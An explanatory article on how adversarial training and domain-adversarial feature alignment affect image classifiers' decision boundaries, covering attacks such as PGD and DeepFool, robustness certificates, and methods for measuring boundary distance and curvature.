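# How adversarial training and domain-adversarial feature alignment change a neural network's decision boundaries, and how to measure and draw them

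## Class boundaries and discriminator boundaries

A decision boundary, or class boundary, is the set of inputs at which a classifier's prediction changes from one class to another. Because a classifier labels every possible input, these boundaries divide the whole input space into regions, one per class. Ordinary image classifiers have boundaries very close to almost every photograph, so a change too small for a person to notice can move an image across one. Adversarial training, the best-established defence, trains the network on images altered in this way. Domain-adversarial feature alignment trains the network until altered and unaltered images look alike in its internal representation. Both methods change the network's weights, which determine its decision boundaries.

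### From pixels to logits

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cat, dog, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These numbers are the coordinates of a point that represents the image in a 3,072-dimensional space, called the input space.

A network that classifies such images has two parts, a feature extractor and a last layer. The feature extractor is every layer before the last. It turns the input x into a shorter list of numbers z, called features (512 of them in the widely used ResNet-18), which are the input's coordinates in feature space. The last layer is linear. For each class i, it computes a raw score fᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ, called the logit, where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. A softmax function usually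 then turns the logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so the prediction stays the same.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes i and j as the set of inputs where the difference between their logits, F = fᵢ − fⱼ, is zero. When there are more than two classes, crossing this surface changes the prediction only where i and j have the two highest logits. If cat and dog tie at a score of 2 while frog scores 5, for example, the prediction is frog on both sides of the tie.

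The condition F = 0 is one equation in n unknowns. Wherever the gradient of F is not zero, one can choose n − 1 of the coordinates freely and solve for the last, so the boundary is a surface of n − 1 dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, that is 3,071 dimensions. A surface with fewer dimensions could not separate two regions, just as a thread cannot divide a room. A flat picture has only two dimensions, so it can show only a small part of the boundary.

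### Flat in feature space, curved in input space

In terms of the features z, F = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + (bᵢ − bⱼ). This function is linear, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space. In input space, the boundary is the set of inputs whose features lie on that hyperplane, and it is generally curved because the feature extractor is nonlinear.

A toy case with two inputs makes this concrete. Let the feature extractor compute z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁², and let the last layer put the boundary at z₂ = 0. In feature space this is a straight line. In input space it is the parabola x₂ = x₁². The last layer contributed none of the bending. (Many real networks use rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero. Their boundaries are strictly a patchwork of flat pieces, but at a slightly coarser scale, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues note in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*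 (2020), a smooth function approximates them well.)

Distances also differ between the two spaces. In the toy case, the inputs (0, 0.5) and (3, 9.5) both have z₂ = 0.5, so both are 0.5 from the boundary in feature space. In input space the first is still 0.5 away, but the second is only about 0.08 away, because the parabola is steep there. The distance from a data point to the nearest class boundary is its margin. An attacker changes pixels, so robustness to attack depends on the margin in input space, which can be small even when the margin in feature space is large.

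### Adversarial examples and how attacks find them

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make the classifier err. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it relative to a point x that the network correctly assigns to class c. A second point is an adversarial example if its largest logit belongs to a class other than c, it lies within a distance ε of x (the perturbation budget), and it is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. An adversarial example therefore exists when the ball of radius ε around x contains a valid image on the other side of a class boundary.

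Distance depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of a perturbation, so a statement about robustness means little unless it names the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight steps on the 255-step scale of each colour) and 0.5 in ℓ2. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single colour value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

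Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that it fools most networks only when its variance is very large, because the boundary is far away in a typical random direction and close only in particular directions. An attack has to search for those directions. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. PGD computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each pixel value, and takes a step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves the image back to the nearest allowed point, and then it repeats the process. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the usual version keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.

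Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives this definition and explains why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Nobody can test every allowed perturbation, so in practice one counts the images on which a given attack fails, and a better attack might succeed on some of them. For example, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty, although its decision boundary was the same in both tests.

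To make such numbers comparable, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved forms of PGD that adapt their step size and each maximise a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the set on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%.

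Under this stricter test, ordinary training gives almost no robustness. The standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% at 8/255. Defended networks do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust of them has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, which is 5.9 points below the clean accuracy of the best undefended model.

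An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the boundary's position. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term gradient masking for a defence that leaves an attack without useful gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this more geometrically, as a local gradient that does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

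Croce and Hein show that rescaling a network's logits can make PGD fail without moving any boundary. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 turns F into 1,000F, which is zero at the same inputs, so the boundaries and predictions stay the same. But the softmax probability of the predicted class becomes so close to 1 that, on a correctly classified image, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in roughly this condition. Its gradient vanished in almost every coordinate, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

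### Two defences and a second kind of boundary

Adversarial training directly aims to keep the class boundary in input space at least ε away from every training image, where ε is the largest perturbation allowed. During training, an attack such as PGD perturbs each image within this limit to raise the loss as much as it can, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Mądry and colleagues draw the intended effect in two dimensions, where an ℓ∞ ball is a square. A straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through some of the squares around them, so a boundary that clears all the squares has to curve between them.

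Domain-adversarial alignment works on the features instead. It was developed for classifiers trained on one kind of data, or domain, and used on another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), Ganin and Lempitsky attached a second classifier to the feature extractor, a domain discriminator, which learns to predict from the features which domain an input came from. The feature extractor is trained to make the discriminator fail, while training the ordinary classifier keeps the features useful for predicting labels. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2020) and *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (AFD; Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2021) apply this idea to adversarial attacks, treating clean images as one domain and adversarial examples as the other. If a perturbed image of a cat has the features of a natural one, the last layer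 should label it a cat.

The domain discriminator is a classifier, so it has a decision boundary, which separates features it classifies as natural from those it classifies as perturbed. This boundary lies in feature space because the discriminator takes features as input. The class boundaries are flat sheets in feature space, but the discriminator in AFD is a small network of several layers, so its boundary can bend. It also takes the class label as input, so it effectively has a separate boundary for each class, such as one between natural and perturbed cats. Moving a discriminator boundary does not necessarily move a class boundary, or vice versa, though the sketch by Bashivan and colleagues, which shows both kinds as dashed and dotted lines, can suggest that it does.

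Aligning natural and perturbed features need not move the class boundary. The discriminator's boundary separates natural examples from perturbed ones, such as cats from altered cats, so its position doesn't measure the distance between cats and dogs. If the alignment succeeds completely, natural and perturbed features have the same distribution, so even the best discriminator does no better than chance and its boundary could lie anywhere. Alignment can still move the class boundary in input space by changing the feature extractor. The classifier's hyperplane in feature space might stay fixed while the feature extractor maps a different set of inputs onto it. Testing whether this happens requires measurements in input space.

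### A boundary with two numbers

To allow exact calculation, suppose each input consists of two numbers that are also its features, so input space and feature space are the same. Two equally common classes have means at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Each class has independent Gaussian noise around its mean, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first feature and 0.05 in the second.

For two Gaussian classes with the same noise, the most accurate rule picks the class whose mean is nearer after each feature is divided by its noise standard deviation. This rule is a linear classifier that weights each feature by its mean divided by its noise variance, which is 1/1 = 1 for the first feature and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the second. It predicts the first class when x₁ + 40x₂ is positive, so the boundary is the line x₁ + 40x₂ = 0, which is nearly horizontal, with a slope of −1/40.

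For members of the first class, the score x₁ + 40x₂ is Gaussian with mean 1 + 4 = 5 and variance 1 + (40 × 0.05)² = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The classifier makes a mistake when the score falls below zero, which is 2.24 standard deviations below the mean and happens 1.3% of the time. The classifier is therefore 98.7% accurate, and no other rule does better on unperturbed data. Most of that accuracy comes from the second feature, which alone would give 97.7%, compared with 84.1% for the first alone.

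The second feature predicts the class very well even though the two class means differ by only 0.2 in it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard image datasets contain many highly predictive but brittle patterns, and that these account for adversarial examples. Two other papers study similar examples. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses a model that mixes a strong feature with weak ones, and *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) tracks how a linear boundary between Gaussian classes tilts.

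If someone retrained this two-feature classifier with a defence, it would be easy to check whether the boundary had moved by comparing the ratio of the weights before and after, along with the constant term if there is one. The line turns if the ratio changes from 1 : 40. If there is no constant term, multiplying both weights by 1,000 doesn't move the line.

Nobody can write down a deep network's class boundary as a formula, and accuracy under attack is an unreliable substitute. On CIFAR-10, one version of AFD has 59.38% accuracy under PGD and 37.33% under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained network that Bashivan and colleagues used for comparison has 40.07% and 36.14%. AFD's lead is therefore 19.31 percentage points under PGD but only 1.19 under AutoAttack. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network is truly robust only if its boundaries are far from the data, which a defence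 that only blocks a particular attack does not achieve. To see how adversarial training changes the boundary, Paiton and colleagues located it around the same 100 test images in two networks of identical architecture, one trained naturally and one adversarially.

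## Measuring the distance from a data point to the class boundary

An image's margin, its distance to the class boundary, usually has to be found by search because the boundary has no usable formula. When the boundary is flat, the distance can be computed exactly from the score difference F and its gradient, and most methods for real networks build on that result.

### The distance to a flat boundary

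Suppose F is linear, F(x) = w·x + b, so that w is its gradient everywhere. A perturbation r changes F by w·r, and it reaches the boundary when w·r = −F(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given length can do:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖′ ‖r‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the perturbation in the chosen norm, and ‖w‖′ is the length of the gradient in the dual norm. The dual of ℓp is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ℓ2 is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values. No perturbation shorter than |F(x)|/‖w‖′ can reach the boundary, and one perturbation of exactly that length does reach it. The distance is therefore

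|F(x)| / ‖w‖′

In ℓ2 the shortest perturbation is parallel to w, perpendicular to the boundary. In ℓ∞ it moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that brings F closer to zero.

The two-feature classifier has F = x₁ + 40x₂, which equals 5 at the class mean (1, 0.1). The ℓ2 length of its gradient is √(1 + 1,600) = 40.01, so the mean is 5/40.01 = 0.125 from the boundary. In ℓ∞ the distance is 5/41 = 0.122. The nearest boundary point in ℓ2 is about (0.997, −0.025), so reaching it changes almost only the second feature. The straight line to the other class's mean crosses the boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 1.005, eight times the shortest ℓ2 distance.

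Rescaling the logits multiplies F and its gradient by the same factor, so this ratio stays the same, unlike the raw difference between logits.

### DeepFool repeats the linear step

On a curved boundary the gradient changes from place to place, so the formula gives only an estimate of the distance. The *DeepFool* attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this estimate repeatedly. It treats the boundary as flat, steps to where the flat boundary would be, computes a new gradient there and steps again, until the class changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across. With more than two classes, each step goes to the nearest linearised boundary, which may not be the boundary with the class that has the second-highest logit. For example, a class whose logit is 2 below the top logit is 0.5 away if the gradient of the difference has length 4, while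 a class whose logit is 3 below is 0.3 away if that length is 10.

The parabola x₂ = x₁² from the previous section shows where the estimate goes wrong. Let F = x₂ − x₁². At the point (1, 0), F is −1 and its gradient is (−2, 1), so the one-step estimate of the distance is 1/√5 = 0.447. That step ends at (0.6, 0.2), short of the curve. Two more steps bring DeepFool to about (0.518, 0.269), which is 0.552 from the start. The nearest point on the parabola is about (0.590, 0.348), at a distance of 0.538.

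So the one-step estimate was too small and DeepFool's distance was slightly too large. From (0, 2), both are much too large. The gradient there is (0, 1), so DeepFool reaches the boundary at (0, 0) in one step and returns 2, although the nearest points on the parabola, one on each side, are only 1.32 away. The one-step estimate can be too small or too large, but DeepFool's final distance is never too small, because it is measured to a real point on or across the boundary.

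The one-step estimate is still useful when speed matters more than accuracy. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a training loss that uses the estimate to enlarge margins, because finding an adversarial example for every image in every batch would take too much computation. The estimate is least reliable far from the training data, where *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that gradients nearly vanish and that an attack with a single signed gradient step became much less effective at locating the boundary.

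*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool's perturbations for two properties of a true shortest ℓ2 perturbation, which ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it there. Many of DeepFool's perturbations went past the boundary, since they still fooled the network after being shortened by several per cent. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular, which should be 1, averaged 0.89 on a small network but 0.14 on a ResNet-18.

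To fix this, SuperDeepFool adds a step after DeepFool reaches the boundary. It takes the gradient at that point, keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient, and continues from there. On the parabola, one such round starting from (1, 0) reduces the distance from 0.552 to 0.539. On a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, the median distance was 0.26 with DeepFool and 0.09 with SuperDeepFool, while five other attacks gave between 0.10 and 0.13. But a perpendicular perturbation isn't always the shortest. DeepFool's bad answer from (0, 2) is already exactly perpendicular to the parabola, so the extra step doesn't change it. Starting the search from a different point could find a shorter perturbation.

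### Upper bounds from attacks

DeepFool and SuperDeepFool are minimum-norm attacks, which search for the closest adversarial example instead of testing a fixed perturbation budget. The distance to any adversarial example they find is an upper bound on the margin, but a closer one may exist. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) makes the same point for boundaries whose equation is known. Even if one boundary point is confirmed to lie outside a ball, another branch of the boundary may enter it.

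A natural approach is to run several attacks and keep the shortest distance found for each image. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found none that always matched the best known distances. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore choose a combination by starting with a pool of minimum-norm attacks and repeatedly giving more computation to whichever one most improves the result per extra query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. One of the attacks is a version of PGD that sets its first search radius with the dual-norm formula, shrinks the radius after a success and widens it after a failure.

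They selected the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the combined attacks approximated the best known distances at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. The best known distance is the smallest that any attack in the comparison found, so even an attack that matches it gives only an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary.

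Measuring the distance for every image also gives robust accuracy at every budget. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images that are correctly classified and whose measured distance exceeds ε. Plotting this share against ε gives a robustness–perturbation curve, and running AutoAttack at its usual budget gives only one point on it. The curves of two networks can cross, so which defence ranks higher can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 of them moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking.

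If the measured distance increases after retraining, the boundary may have moved away, or the attack may have become less effective. The size of the measured increase can also depend heavily on the choice of attack. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, the median distance measured with DeepFool was 4.4 times as large for an adversarially trained network as for a naturally trained one (1.36 against 0.31). With SuperDeepFool, it was 8.9 times as large (0.80 against 0.09), because DeepFool had overestimated the naturally trained network's distances by a larger factor.

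### Lower bounds and exact distances

A certificate is a radius within which the prediction provably cannot change, so it is a lower bound on the margin. One can compute it from a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting radius in ℓ2 as the gap between the two highest logits divided by (√2 × L). The √2 appears because one logit can fall while the other rises.

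The parabola shows why such certificates are often small. The gradient of F has length √(4x₁² + 1), which is at most 6.08 for x₁ between −3 and 3. With 6.08 as the constant, the certificate at (0, 0.5) is 0.5/6.08 = 0.08, although the true distance is 0.5. The certificate is this small because the constant depends on the steepest part of the region, and F is less steep near (0, 0.5). If the constant only has to hold within 0.5 of the point, it falls to 1.41 and the certificate rises to 0.35.

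Multiplying the constants of a deep network's layers gives a valid L, but usually one far larger than necessary. Brau and colleagues therefore focus on networks built so that each layer has a constant of 1, and trained to enlarge the gap between logits. If the gradient of F also has length exactly 1 around the boundary, F equals the distance to the boundary there, and the certificate is exact. Another certified method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its radius applies to the voting classifier, so it doesn't measure the distance to the original network's boundary.

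Methods that track the network's individual units can give tighter bounds than a single constant. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact distance on small networks, computed in less than a ten-thousandth of the exact method's running time. It also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum ℓ1 distance to a ReLU network's class boundary to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units.

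In principle, one can compute the exact distance for a network of rectified linear units, because such a network divides the input space into convex pieces and is linear on each. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that searches these pieces outwards from the data point. It lists the faces of the piece that contains the point, in order of distance, and takes the nearest. If that face belongs to the class boundary, its distance is the margin and the search ends. Otherwise, GeoCert crosses into the neighbouring piece, adds its faces to the list and again takes the nearest. If the search stops early, it still gives a valid lower bound on the margin, because the distance to the next face on the list is always such a bound.

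The exact problem is hard because there are many pieces, and each can have as many faces as the network has units. It is NP-complete for ℓ∞ distance. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used a different exact method, encoding each unit's on or off state as a variable for an optimisation solver, and obtained exact robust accuracy for classifiers of MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Solvers have improved greatly since then, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that difficult cases are still often infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

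In practice, attacks usually give an upper bound on the distance from an image to the boundary, and certification may give a much smaller lower bound. A defence has provably moved the boundary away from a particular image only if the lower bound after training exceeds the upper bound before it. With attacks alone, the strength of the evidence depends on how thoroughly the measurer searched for closer points across the boundary.

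### From the feature-space margin to the input-space margin

Measuring the margin in feature space needs no search. The boundary between two classes is flat there, so the distance to it is exactly the gap between their logits divided by the length of wᵢ − wⱼ. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, the input-space margin is at least the feature-space margin divided by K. This is because an input change of size d moves the features by at most Kd, and the features must move by at least the feature-space margin to reach the boundary.

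Without K, we can infer very little from the feature-space margin about the distance to the class boundary in input space. Suppose someone multiplies every feature by 1,000 and divides the last layer's weights by 1,000. The logits and the class boundaries in input space stay the same, but the feature-space margin and K both become 1,000 times larger. Training that only rewards wide gaps in feature space could produce some of this stretching. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore enlarges the feature-space margin while controlling the Lipschitz constant.

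For some networks, a measurement that takes little compute may still rank images correctly by their distance from the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network margin-consistent if images closer to the boundary in input space are also closer to it in feature space. If the last layer's weight vectors are all equally far apart, the gap between the top two logits is proportional to the feature-space margin. In a margin-consistent network, that gap can rank images by fragility, but it doesn't give their distance from the boundary in pixels. A defence that retrains the feature extractor may change how the two distances are related, so researchers have to check margin consistency again with attacks on each new network.

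### Beyond the nearest point

A margin describes one point on a surface with thousands of dimensions. The rest of the boundary could be far away, with a thin spike reaching towards the image, or it could stay close in many directions. To tell these cases apart, Paiton and colleagues measure distances across a whole subspace around each image:

1. They search for a short perturbation that changes the class and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. An optimiser minimises the perturbation's length, times a penalty coefficient, plus the reciprocal of the classification loss.
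2. They repeat the search with the added condition that the new perturbation must be perpendicular to all earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 they stop after 50 directions per image.
3. They take the subspace that the first few directions span and draw 100 random directions within it, spread evenly over all orientations. They do this for subspaces of increasing dimension.
4. Along each random direction, they locate the boundary by binary search.
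5. They discard boundary points that lie outside the pixel limits.

Binary search starts with one point on each side of the boundary, tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different classes. Ten rounds narrow the interval about a thousandfold. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, use it because adversarial examples lie near the boundary but not on it. They stop when the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001, and give up if a midpoint falls into a third class. If the line between the two starting points crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing but not necessarily the first.

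In the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.25 reduced accuracy to 1.91% along the first direction and to 10.48% along the tenth. So most images are within 0.25 of a boundary even along the tenth perpendicular direction.

To test for gaps between the axes, Paiton and colleagues compute a distance coefficient, which is the largest boundary distance among the random directions divided by the largest distance along the axes of the subspace. If the close boundary consisted of separate spikes along the axes, most random directions would pass between them and the coefficient would be high. In most cases the distance rose smoothly between the axes, and it grew more slowly than the number of dimensions. Less often, the boundary receded much farther between two axes. The researchers conclude that the boundary stays close to the image throughout large, continuous subspaces,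 which is evidence against isolated spikes.

Two features of the method could make the ratio too low. The procedure discards boundary points that fall outside the pixel limits, and the most distant points are the most likely to do so. In some subspaces, only about 40% of the sampled directions remained for the naturally trained network and about 60% for the adversarially trained one. The ratio also depends on a maximum, which tends to rise with the number of samples. The team's check that 100 directions are enough covers the mean but not the maximum. Across ten random seeds for one image, the mean distance was 0.0933, with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

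The number of close directions also depends on the quality of the attack. If the first perturbation is the shortest possible, all later directions run parallel to a flat boundary and never meet it. But suppose a flat boundary is 0.10 away and the attack returns a direction 45° from the perpendicular. That direction meets the boundary at a distance of 0.141, and a second direction at a right angle to it can meet the boundary at the same distance, giving two close directions for a single flat boundary.

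### Clipping destroys right angles

Many attacks keep pixel values valid by adding the perturbation and then clipping the result, which sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Clipping is harmless for a single adversarial example if the distance is measured afterward, but it changes each direction in a perpendicular set differently, so the directions may no longer be perpendicular.

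For example, the perturbations (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3) to a pair of black pixels are perpendicular. The second would make the first pixel darker than black, so clipping changes it to (0, 0.3), and the angle between them shrinks from 90° to about 72°. MNIST images have large black backgrounds, so the same thing happens at hundreds of pixels at once.

Paiton and colleagues found this error in two earlier estimates. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) counted the dimensions of adversarial subspaces with a set of perpendicular vectors, but clipped the images before passing them to the network. In a test on 100 MNIST images, no two clipped vectors were still perpendicular. He, Li and Song (2018) measured boundary distances along 784 random perpendicular directions, intended to cover the whole input space of MNIST. After clipping, the angles were far below 90°, so the directions were concentrated in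 part of that space. The clipped images can still be adversarial examples, and the vectors may still be linearly independent, but the number of vectors is no longer a count of perpendicular adversarial directions. Paiton and colleagues avoid the problem by enforcing both the pixel limits and perpendicularity during the search.

### What to report with a distance

A distance should be reported with its norm, because no fixed factor converts distances from one norm to another. For a flat boundary, the ℓ2 margin is about 55 times the ℓ∞ margin if the gradient has entries of equal size in all 3,072 pixel values, but the two margins are equal if only one entry is nonzero. Some papers, including one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, divide the distance by the length of the image vector, so their numbers are not comparable with raw distances.

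A study that uses an attack to measure distance to the boundary should report the attack's settings and success rate as well as its name. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that, on a robustly trained MNIST network, cutting one attack from 1,000 iterations to 100 increased the median distance it measured fourfold. Another attack succeeded on only 4.63% of the images. An average over only those images would describe a small and unusual group, so a study should report the failures too.

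The number of images limits how small a difference we can detect. If half the images have a margin above some ε, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points with 100 images, as Paiton and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 1.6 points with 1,000 images, as Scionis and colleagues used for each network.

The average margin depends on how one counts misclassified images, even when the boundary stays the same. Suppose 90 of 100 images are correctly classified with a mean margin of 1.0, and the other 10 are misclassified and lie on average 0.3 from the nearest boundary. The overall mean is 1.0 if one leaves out the errors, 0.93 if one includes their distances, 0.90 if one counts them as zero and 0.87 if one counts them as negative. All four conventions are defensible. Comparing two networks only on images that both classify correctly is fair, but it excludes any images that only the defended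 network misclassifies. The treatment of misclassified images also matters for certificates, because a certificate on a misclassified image guarantees only that the prediction stays wrong nearby.

Pixel limits can only increase a margin, because they exclude some boundary points. The limited distance is the relevant one for an attacker who must submit a valid image, but the unlimited distance may be more natural for studying the boundary's geometry. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues leave the limits out of most of their explanations, because security is not their main concern and they also consider data other than images. The difference is large on MNIST, where Paiton and colleagues sampled directions in six-dimensional subspaces around the images and found that 90% of them met the naturally trained network's boundary only outside the valid pixel range.

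## Measuring the curvature and size of the boundary

Two boundaries can be equally close to an image but lie at very different distances in most directions, so distinguishing them requires measuring their curvature. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 0.1 away. If the boundary is flat, its distance in a direction at an angle θ to the perpendicular is 0.1/cos θ, which is 0.2 at 60°. If the boundary is a sphere centered on the image, it is 0.1 away in every direction. The difference is much larger for random directions in 3,072 dimensions, because most of them are nearly parallel to the flat boundary. Half point away from it and never meet it, and most of the others meet it more than 5 away.

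### Principal curvatures and the shape operator

At a boundary point, the gradient of F = fᵢ − fⱼ is perpendicular to the boundary. The directions perpendicular to the gradient form the tangent space, which has n − 1 dimensions. The plane through the point that contains the gradient and one tangent direction cuts the boundary in a curve. If the circle that best fits this curve at the point has radius R, the curvature in that tangent direction is 1/R.

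*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) defines the principal curvatures one at a time. The first is the largest curvature in any tangent direction, the second is the largest among tangent directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. With n input dimensions, the boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point, which is 3,071 for CIFAR-10 images with their 3,072 input values.

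Paiton and colleagues treat curvature as positive where the boundary bends around the correctly classified image and negative where it bends away. In the example above, the flat boundary has curvature 0 and the sphere has curvature 10. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 0.2 bending around the image (curvature 5), the distance to it at 60° would be 0.13. If the same sphere bent away (curvature −5), a line at 60° would miss it.

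At the nearest boundary point, the boundary's curvature toward the input cannot exceed one divided by the distance, or a neighbouring point would be closer. This limit can reveal when an attack has missed the nearest point. From (0, 2), DeepFool stopped at (0, 0) on the parabola x₂ = x₁², and the perpendicularity test could not detect the mistake. The parabola's curvature at (0, 0) is 2, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 for a distance of 2, so a closer point must exist.

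The shape operator is a linear map that describes all the curvatures at a point. It takes a tangent direction and returns the rate at which the unit normal N = ∇F/|∇F| turns along that direction. Its eigenvectors are the directions of extreme bending, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures.

To compute it, let H be the Hessian of F, the matrix of its second derivatives. A small step v along the surface changes the gradient by Hv. The part of Hv along N only lengthens or shortens the gradient, so the matrix P = I − NNᵀ removes it. Dividing by |∇F| gives the turning rate of the unit perpendicular, and a second P on the right restricts v to the tangent space:

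S = P H P / |∇F|

The sign of the curvature depends on which way N points. Paiton and colleagues' convention adds a minus sign when F is the correct class's logit minus the other's. Rescaling the logits multiplies H and |∇F| by the same factor, so S stays the same. But curvature is an inverse length, so its value for pixels between 0 and 1 is 255 times its value for pixels between 0 and 255.

S is an n × n matrix with n eigenvalues, one more than the surface has curvatures. The extra eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is N, is always zero because PN = 0, and it has to be dropped.

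For example, a sphere of radius r is the set where F = |x|² − r² is zero. On the sphere, the gradient 2x has length 2r, and H is 2I. Because P² = P, S = 2P/(2r) = P/r. P leaves every tangent direction unchanged and sends N to zero, so S has eigenvalue 1/r with multiplicity n − 1 and eigenvalue 0 with multiplicity 1.

The mean curvature can be near zero even where the boundary is strongly curved in some directions. A boundary with one curvature of 10 and 3,070 of zero has a mean of 0.003, and a saddle with curvatures of 2 and −2 has a mean of zero. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they examined. They also restricted the shape operator to subspaces and found much larger curvatures in those spanned by adversarial directions than in random ones. Sampling random directions would therefore underestimate the boundary's curvature.

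### A dispute over the formula

Paiton and colleagues report that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, including the one above, which Poole and colleagues used. They tested the formulas on spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions with radii r of 0.1, 1 and 10, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. For each formula, they averaged the absolute error over all the eigenvalues it returned. Their own method was exact up to rounding error. The table gives four of the nine cases for two earlier formulas, with the errors that the algebra predicts.

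| n | r | Normalised gradient, reported | (1/r)/n | Unnormalised gradient, reported | Unnormalised gradient, from the algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31,000 | 7,960 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 72 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 150,000 | 1,592 |

Poole and colleagues' formula uses the normalised gradient N. All nine errors reported for it equal (1/r)/n, which is the average error if n − 1 eigenvalues are correct and the zero eigenvalue along N is treated as a curvature that should equal 1/r. Poole and colleagues count only the other n − 1 eigenvalues as principal curvatures. Leaving out the zero removes the error on the sphere.

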